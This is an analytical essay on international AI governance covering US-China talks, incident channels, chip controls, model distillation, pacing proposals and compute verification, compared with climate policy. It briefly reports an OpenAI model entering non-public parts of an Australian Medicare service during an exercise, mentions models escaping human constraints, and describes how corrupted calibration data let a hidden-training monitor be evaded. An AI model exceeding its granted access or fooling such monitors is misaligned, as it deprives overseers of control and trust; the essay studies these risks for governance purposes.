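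Fear of losing investment and access has the same effect. Chatham House thinks that the UK delayed regulation to attract American investment, that the EU softened its approach partly for fear of an American backlash, and that many developing countries put access to technology before strict rules. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep access to the best American models. Rivalry contributes indirectly, because each power uses technology to attract partners, but a single dominant supplier could have even more influence over its customers.

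Rivalry is therefore most convincing as an explanation for why the agreements lack verification and limits on military AI that the strongest powers accept. It explains less about why the civilian declarations shifted their focus from catastrophic risk to development, which many countries wanted for their own reasons.

### What signatures cannot show

The number of endorsers of the New Delhi summit text is uncertain. Reports from the time gave 88, and some called all of them countries although two were organisations. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, later gave 91. Neither figure shows how many would have signed a stricter text. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's point about compliance also applies to signatures, since a high number may only mean that the text requires very little.

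Counting signatories also gives every state the same weight. By the UN panel's figures, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. An agreement signed by every country except these two would cover only about a tenth of that computing power. This is one reason their direct dealings may matter more than any of the summits. Companies, which do not sign agreements between states, also make most of the important decisions.

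Endorsing a voluntary declaration has almost no downside for a government and earns it some goodwill, so a refusal is sometimes more informative than a signature. A government that refuses probably cares about the wording or the precedent. The American vote against the UN panel, which only Paraguay joined, is better evidence of what the United States would resist than its signature in New Delhi is of what it would do.

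## Dealings between the United States and China on AI

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of accidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither has publicly agreed to limit what it builds. Each round of talks has also come within weeks of a step by one or both to hold the other back:

| Date | Talks or agreement | Unilateral steps around the same time |
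|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First AI talks, in Geneva | The US raises tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars |
| November 2024 | Statement on nuclear weapons, in Lima | The US tightens chip controls, and China bans exports of three minerals to the US |
| May 2026 | Agreement in Beijing to start new AI talks | The White House accuses Chinese entities of stealing American AI |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in Washington | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models |
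| November 2026 | Leaders' meeting in Shenzhen | The US tightens chip controls again |

The timing of US chip rule changes near summits does not prove bad faith. The United States has changed these rules so often that some changes would have fallen near a summit by chance, and a government may also tighten its rules before a meeting to have something to trade.

### Geneva and Lima

Officials from the two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

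Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, but it probably required little of them, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. It is also nearly impossible to verify, because states keep their nuclear command systems highly secret. And a human could formally make the decision while relying on an AI system's judgment that an attack was under way.

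### The Washington summit

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the United States, under President Trump, and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials said such talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say very little.

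The new dialogue began in New York in September, as part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to China Central Television. Because the same officials were discussing both AI risks and tariffs, they could more easily trade concessions on one for concessions on the other, but a tariff dispute could also interrupt the work on safety.

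Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own summary of what the leaders had agreed. China's appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American summary is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

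| | Chinese summary | American summary |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of AI | Risks and benefits of SI |
| Next exchange | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For AI incidents | For SI incidents |
| Agreement on the term "super intelligence" | Not mentioned | Both leaders agreed to use it |

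The choice between "super intelligence" and "AI incidents" could matter in a crisis. If the channel covers only the most advanced models, it might exclude a faulty military drone or a faked video of a general, whereas "AI incidents" would include both. The difference may be only stylistic, however, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The forum is meant to prevent misunderstandings, but the two governments disagree about whether they agreed on a name.

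Neither summary defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what notice each side would give the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

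In June 2026 an OpenAI model accidentally entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. *Information Age* reports that the Australian government did not learn of this until September. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Chinese officials would have had to guess whether it was an accident. The American government could not have warned them until OpenAI told it, and a warning would have meant admitting that an American system had broken into a Chinese one.

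CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum may be as useful as the AI channel if one side has minutes to decide whether a strange event is an attack.

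### The November exchange

The two sides described the agenda for November differently. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected them to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command. He also said there should be "no illusions" about their differences.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss") that the two sides define what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not. It also called for more countries to have a voice. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already ruled out anything like this, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward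 global governance". The proposed penalty for failing to report an incident is more demanding than anything in the published American plans.

It is unclear whether the exchange took place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman was asked when the dialogue would first meet and referred the question to the responsible department (Beijing Daily). On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin published an opinion article by Gilad Abiri (2026) with a caption that still described the exchange as due in November. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have counted as the exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue.

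### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, though he said the technology's harmful elements needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account included Trump's call for cooperation on "super intelligence" but described no specific safety mechanism.

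The most important claim about the meeting came from Bessent the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. Later in the interview he says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second promise is much weaker, because it would allow a general to order an attack and leave a swarm of drones to choose every target.

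According to EconoTimes, the Chinese account supports the general idea of human control but not the specific military promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the promise would work. Until China confirms the wording, the promise rests on one American official's description of a private conversation. It is therefore less certain than the narrower nuclear statement of 2024, which both governments published.

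Even a signed promise to keep weapons under human control would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a weapon that needs a human's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight. The two governments might still keep the promise out of self-interest, since commanders generally want to control their own weapons and neither government wants to start a war by accident.

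### Chips

The United States has tried since 2022 to limit China's access to the chips that train advanced AI. The strictness of the controls has varied:

| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools to make them |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first limits |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip made for China |
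| August 2025 | Allows H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25 percent share |
| November 2026 | Keeps the H200 as the limit and restricts access to chips in overseas data centres |

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in another country. In the last change to the controls, on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department took steps to restrict this too.

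Supporters believe the controls widen the American lead, and a wider lead could in principle allow more caution. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that denying China chips would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams take the most risk when the race is close, which gives this argument some support. But the controls would have this effect only if the leader slowed down, and they don't require it to do so.

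The H200 sales are also hard to reconcile with the view that everything depends on staying ahead. A government that thought a Chinese lead would be as bad as extinction would hardly sell China America's second-best chips for a quarter of the revenue. The strategic defence of the sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, but so far China has bought few of the chips. Bessent told CNBC that there had been a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind.

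Weak demand also gives the United States less to bargain with. A promise to relax the controls could once have persuaded China to show some restraint, but it is less persuasive if Beijing would rather its companies did not buy the chips. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions will only speed up self-sufficiency. These commentators may be presenting a setback as an advantage, since Chinese developers would probably still be better off with more computing power.

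### Minerals and the trade truce

China's strongest countermeasure has been to restrict exports of minerals. In December 2024, a day after new American chip controls, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In October 2025 it announced much broader controls on rare earths, metals needed for products such as electric motors and chip-making machines. These controls would have required foreign companies to get China's permission to export some goods containing even traces of Chinese material.

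Three weeks later the two presidents agreed a truce in South Korea. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed mineral controls and to end its retaliation against American chip makers. China announced only that it would suspend the October measures for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of companies it had blacklisted.

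Xinhua reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to extend the truce. In November, however, AsiaOne reported that the tariff part still seemed to depend on another meeting in Miami in mid-December.

The truce is the best example of restraint in this relationship, and it worked through mutual threats. Each side could hurt the other and would notice a breach within weeks because factories would stop receiving parts. Neither condition holds for a secret training run. A government might not learn of one for months, and it has no obvious response that would undo the rival's progress.

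Mineral controls could in theory enforce an AI agreement, as trade penalties do in a climate club. China could threaten to withhold rare earths if American companies exceeded an agreed pace, and the United States could do the same with chips. But both governments have used these threats to get better access to technology, not to slow its development.

### Copying models

Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs far less than discovering the same abilities by trial and error. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

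In a memo before the Beijing summit, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The Next Web reported that three American security agencies made a similar accusation against six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, on 8 September, about two weeks before Xi came to Washington. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

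People disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a motive for their answer, since American officials would rather blame copying than admit that the chip controls have failed, and Chinese companies want credit for their own research.

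The extent to which Chinese developers rely on copying American models affects the argument over whether the United States should slow AI development. If they mostly copy, slower American progress would eventually slow China too, because there would be less to copy. An official who believes this has less reason to fear that China would race ahead during an American slowdown. However, Chinese developers could still catch up with existing models and might then continue on their own.

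### The American argument over pacing

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

In November Amodei set out more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under these, American law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

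The usual objection to slowing AI development is that China would not slow down. According to Berkowitz, Trump has said that staying ahead of China matters most in AI. When he announced the incident channel in September, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The objection depends on the size of the American lead and how fast Chinese developers advance during each wait. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and wait 90 days before each new generation of models. If Chinese developers keep advancing at full speed, two waits will erase the lead. If they advance at only half speed because they have no new American models to copy, it will take four. With a lead of one month, a single wait would put China ahead if its developers kept advancing at full speed. Supporters and critics of pacing could therefore disagree only about the size of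 the lead and still reach opposite conclusions.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made a different objection. *Axios* reports that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use the law to protect the companies already in the lead. He could make the same objection if China accepted the same rules, which suggests that part of the American opposition to pacing does not depend on China. Domestic opponents of climate treaties likewise had reasons besides the exemption for developing countries.

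Supporters of pacing also have mixed motives, since Anthropic would be one of the companies best able to meet strict rules. But Amodei announced in the same November essay that Anthropic had taken a small step without waiting for a law, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company's delay has little effect because its rivals largely determine how fast the whole field moves.

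### The Chinese debate

Publications from some Chinese institutions have made it harder to argue that China would race regardless. In November 2026 an essay on global AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

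Officials read *Qiushi* for guidance, so the essay is better evidence of elite opinion than a speech to foreigners would be, but it does not commit China to anything. The government has promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a system, while it continues to support the industry's growth and domestic chips. Fear of losing control could lead the government to accept a mutual limit, or only to regulate its companies more closely while they catch up.

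China also has a strategic reason to call for international rules. Because it is behind the United States, it would give up less if both stopped, and it would gain the most if only the United States did. In September, a foreign ministry spokesman repeated that China wants the United Nations to have the central role in making those rules (Xinhua's Japanese service). That would suit China, which has good relations with many developing countries, even if it had no fear of AI.

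Each side also uses the other as an excuse. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Shortly before Shenzhen, the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries. A Chinese spokeswoman responded by criticising "closed and exclusive" circles (China News Service), although China had founded its own AI organisation with no Western members. Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators took the American interest in talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the race. If officials think the same way, an offer to cooperate may make the other side more confident of winning.

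### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

On capability, the record so far looks most like a prisoner's dilemma. The United States restricts chips and rejects limits that might cost it the lead, while China defends distillation and builds its own supply. On accidents, the situation is closer to an assurance game or even to shared interests, since neither country gains from a false alarm that leads to war. Governments can cooperate on preventing accidents for years while they race on capability, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles.

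But distrustful states race in both games, and the agreements do little to show which one this is because they are so cheap.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer initially thinks an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma are equally likely. If the states would agree to an incident channel with probability 90 percent in an assurance game and 80 percent in a prisoner's dilemma, seeing them agree raises the probability of an assurance game only from 50 to 53 percent. If a government would offer to open its data centres to foreign inspectors with probability 30 percent in an assurance game and 3 percent in a prisoner's dilemma, such an offer would raise the probability of an assurance game from 50 to 91 percent. The lack of an offer is weak evidence, lowering that probability only to 42 percent, because even states that wanted mutual restraint would usually be too secretive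 to make one.

Some actions would be more informative than further statements. A government in an assurance game should want its restraint to be visible, so it should be willing to accept checks on itself as well as demand them of its rival, and able to name the conditions under which it would slow down. Neither government has publicly made such an offer on advanced AI. If the United States is using chip controls to buy time for safety, American development should become slower or more careful as the lead widens, whereas a government that simply wants to win will keep going.

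The incident channel could provide a smaller test of each government's interest in shared safety. A government that reported its own accident would be embarrassed and might reveal what its most advanced models can do, so a state that cared only about its position would keep quiet unless the other side was likely to find out anyway. Reporting a serious accident that the other government had not noticed would be better evidence of that interest than the agreement to set up the channel.

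## Comparing AI with climate: which is harder to govern?

AI and climate differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters most, although many writers use the record of climate policy to predict how AI governance will go. Which is harder to govern also depends on the kind of AI agreement. States can agree on a hotline for accidents much more easily than on a limit on developing the most advanced AI, which is the closest counterpart to an emissions limit.

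### How many must agree

China and the United States together produce about 40 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, and nearly two hundred other countries produce the rest. By contrast, the two powers have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel. The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated. A few companies control it, whereas no comparable group controls the world's coal and oil. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

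Fewer parties should make bargaining over AI easier, though Snidal's work suggests that states worry more about relative gains when they have one main rival. The number of parties may also grow, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. More states and companies could eventually break an agreement.

### Whether restraint pays

A country that replaces coal with solar power gets cleaner air and often cheaper electricity, whatever other countries do, but most of the climate benefit goes abroad. A great power that slows its AI development may keep more of the benefit. Suppose two states are racing and each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a global disaster. The total chance is 19 percent. If one state stops and the other doesn't speed up, the chance falls to 10 percent. By acting alone, the first state has cut the danger it faces by nearly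 half, which no country could do with climate change.

Restraint may also be riskier for a country in AI than in climate. A country that closes its coal plants does not usually put its security at risk, but one that pauses AI development may give its rival a military lead. As in the race models, whether a pause benefits the country overall depends on how much worse it thinks an AI disaster would be than losing the race.

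### How fast the harm arrives

The planet has recently warmed by about 0.03°C a year. The harm is slow but close to permanent, because temperatures would stay high for centuries after emissions stopped unless people removed carbon dioxide from the air. Governments that fail to agree one year can try again the next, but the damage from each delay adds up.

Software can do harm much faster than greenhouse gas emissions can. In 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, 2026). Once people have copied a dangerous AI model, a government cannot recall it, even by switching off a data centre.

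Politicians have an excuse to delay action on climate change because most of the damage will come after they leave office. An AI disaster could happen during their term, which gives them a stronger reason to prevent it but less time to learn how. In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published by Just Security, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman describes a dilemma that David Collingridge identified about half a century ago. Governments could easily control a new technology, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become slow and expensive. Climate policy reached the second stage long ago, and AI could reach it within a few years.

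### How far experts agree

The UN's scientific panel on climate change concluded in 2021 that humans have unequivocally warmed the planet, and almost all published climate research agrees. AI researchers are much more divided about the danger of AI. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Researchers cannot settle this disagreement by measurement, because the systems they fear most do not exist yet. Even for existing systems, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) finds that AI capabilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

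Scientific agreement on climate change has not been enough to bring about the emissions cuts needed. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that cooperation may also depend on how precisely scientists can locate a catastrophic threshold. Climate scientists cannot yet do this well, and AI researchers know even less about where a threshold for AI might be.

### Checking emissions

Countries mostly estimate their carbon dioxide emissions by multiplying the amount of each fuel they burn by its carbon content. This gives fairly accurate totals if the fuel statistics are right, but they sometimes aren't. In 2015 China's revised figures showed that it had burned up to 17 percent more coal a year than it had reported. Estimates for methane, farming and forests are less certain. Satellites can detect large methane leaks and measure carbon dioxide from some big power stations without the host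 country's permission, but they cannot yet replace national inventories.

Small errors in counting emissions don't matter much, because the harm depends on the total. A country that hides 1 percent of its emissions does roughly 1 percent more damage than it admits. But a single hidden AI project could defeat the purpose of an agreement, so AI inspectors would have to meet a much higher standard.

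### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), one of several recent papers on how to meet that standard, quotes Vice President Vance, who said he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development because China might not pause too. Neither country can currently be sure what the other is doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that even domestic rules, such as the EU's AI Act, rely on developers' own figures for how much computing they used.

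Inspectors can already visit data centres, electricity use shows roughly how much computing goes on there, and cloud companies keep records of who rents their chips. None of these methods reliably shows what an uncooperative operator is computing. Chips that count their own operations could help, as could mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model, but neither is ready for use in a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

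Devices outside the chip could arrive sooner. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think developers might build some within months. In one of their schemes, equipment on a data centre's network records a short code for everything that passes through it. The code reveals nothing about the data, but nobody can later change the data without breaking the match. The state being checked then submits the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Software there checks that the data matches the code and that the computation followed the rules, without showing either side the other's secrets.

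Harack and colleagues judged how far states could verify several kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These are expert judgments, and few of the methods have been tested under realistic conditions. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a sensor clamped to the power supply of a single AI chip. Software learned the patterns of current when the chip was idle or answering queries, and raised an alarm when the current departed from those patterns. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

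At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though an estimate based on one alarm is very uncertain. The test also used a small model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. More seriously, an operator could corrupt the recordings that inspectors use to calibrate the monitor. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

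Sensors are also no use at a site that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of verification do. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI has located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 powerful chips. A state could in principle spread 500,000 chips over a hundred smaller sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many such sites.

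Inspectors could combine methods to make cheating harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. If each missed a violation half the time and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. But a hidden site could defeat every layer that depends on monitoring known chips.

States could verify a simple ban sooner than a detailed rule, because checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies this principle in a draft treaty that requires states to power off any AI chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. States would also lose the harmless uses of those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that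 verification is probably feasible even if states need it very soon, but that it would take substantial political will and most methods still need years of research.

### The Tragedy Index

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) tries to measure how hard different problems are to solve collectively. Its "Tragedy Index" rates each problem on five conditions. A low rating counts as 10, medium as 100, high as 1,000 and extreme as 10,000. The index is the fifth root of the product of the five numbers, so it is zero if any condition is absent.

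| Condition | Climate change | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number and variety of actors | High | High |
| Harm that each does to others | High | High |
| Pressure on each not to cooperate | Medium | Extreme |
| Collective loss if cooperation fails | Extreme | Extreme |
| Difficulty of enforcement | High | Extreme |
| **Index** | **1,000** | **3,981** |

Dasdan concludes that AI is "orders-of-magnitude" harder than climate change, but by the paper's own figures it is about four times harder. That ratio depends on the scale, in which each step up multiplies the rating by 10, a choice Dasdan admits is "somewhat arbitrary". If each step multiplied the rating by 2, AI would score only 1.5 times as high as climate change, and if each multiplied it by 100, AI would score 16 times as high.

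The ratings are also open to dispute. Dasdan gives nuclear rivalry a low rating for the number of actors because few states take part, and the same could apply to the most advanced AI. AI's extreme rating for enforcement rests on the claim that nobody can verify software development, but the research on chips and data centres at least partly contradicts this. If AI had a low rating for actors and a high one for enforcement, its index would be 1,000, the same as for climate change. A footnote puts current AI competition at about 1,000, though its ratings produce 1,585.

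The rating for pressure not to cooperate has a deeper problem. Dasdan argues that whoever won an AI race would probably deploy an unsafe system and suffer the disaster along with everyone else, so winning would be worse than nothing. But a state that believed this would have no reason to race against a rival that had stopped. That would be closer to an assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma that the index assumes. The index is a useful list of things to compare, but it does not establish that AI is harder to govern.

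### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask whether AI safety is a public good in the same sense as a stable climate. The outcome is a public good, since a world without AI disasters is safer for everyone. But the means of achieving it often aren't, because companies can keep their testing methods secret, and chips and researchers busy with one project are unavailable to others.

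Safety research can also make AI more capable. A technique that makes a system more reliable makes it more useful to an army, so a state may refuse to share the technique with a rival. Blomquist and colleagues think some work, such as procedures for responding to accidents, is separate enough from capabilities to share. They also worry that making safety everyone's responsibility could weaken the pressure on the few companies and states that create most of the danger.

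Public goods differ in how individual efforts combine. The climate depends on the sum of all countries' emissions. Some parts of AI safety depend on the weakest link, because one careless developer could cause a disaster that harms everyone. A state then gains little from being much more careful than its rival, but it may be willing to match a rival that is careful, as in an assurance game. Other parts need only one success, because if a single laboratory found and published a dependable way to control advanced AI, everyone could use it. Penalties designed to stop free riding on emissions would not necessarily solve either problem.

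A great power might also pay for some AI safety by itself, like the member of Olson's "privileged" group who gains enough from a shared good to provide it alone. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately could still push each other into a race.

### Does progress need a crisis?

Chesterman sees the climate crisis as the clearest example of the world's failure to solve collective action problems, and thinks the same failure is frustrating AI governance. The companies and governments best able to control AI have the least interest in doing so. Climate governance has a similar mismatch, since small islands have the most to lose while large emitters have the most influence. Writing when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Chesterman concluded that governments would have to change these incentives or wait for a crisis.

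Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, develop the second possibility, arguing that rapid progress may come only when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. A crisis draws attention to a danger, lets leaders act quickly and makes it harder for opponents to block change. Wilkinson and colleagues think governments should prepare for a crisis by drafting agreements and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies.

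Wilkinson and colleagues' best historical examples of crises that led to international cooperation are the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which led to binding agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter international banking rules. The WannaCry cyberattack prompted reforms in Britain but little international change. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments blamed each other and competed for vaccines, and the later Pandemic Agreement left important commitments non-binding. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to cooperation if it hurts all the major powers alike, has a clear cause, and falls in a field with respected experts and existing institutions.

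These cases show that a crisis can help governments agree, but not that they need one. Wilkinson and colleagues chose cases in which a crisis had happened, so the cases can't show how often states agree without one. One of their own examples suggests that a crisis isn't necessary. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in cooling, under an amendment to the Montreal Protocol. A draft had been ready for years, and no sudden disaster forced them to adopt it.

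A crisis could also make rivals compete harder. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed that nuclear weapons were terrible, but also that no great power could safely be without them. Chesterman notes that governments negotiated the International Atomic Energy Agency while people still felt the effects of the bombing. But the agency did not open until 1957. By then, the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union had built its own bomb.

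An AI disaster, such as a cyberattack by an escaped AI system, could also make states both more afraid of losing control and more eager to win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, those two changes could cancel out, and the states would keep racing. If the disaster hurt only one country, its rival might see a chance to overtake it, or the victim might mistake the accident for an attack. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 turned out better and led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, perhaps because it frightened both governments and killed few people, but an AI crisis might not be so limited.

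### The case that AI is easier

The strongest reasons for optimism about governing AI are that a few states and companies lead its development, that the chips come from even fewer factories, and that a loss of control would hurt even the winner of a race. Limiting the most advanced AI would disrupt existing industries less than rapidly ending the use of fossil fuels, which still supply about 80 percent of the world's energy. People could keep using the AI systems they already had. Investors would still resist, since Wilkinson and colleagues cite industry estimates of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026.

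The shared danger will restrain governments only if they believe in it, and experts disagree about the danger from AI far more than about climate change. The concentration of chip-making may also help less than it appears to, because the most important factories are in the United States and countries friendly to it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what, which could be in place within about a year. They designed these checks mainly to enforce American export controls, but say the checks could also help monitor future international agreements. China would have reason to suspect that an inspection system built on such checks was meant to hold it back.

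Timing makes the choice harder. If the two powers agreed soon, they would have few other countries to persuade, but they would have to rely on crude checks such as inspections and switching off chips. If they waited for better checks, China might build its own supply of advanced chips, and more countries might become able to develop dangerous systems.
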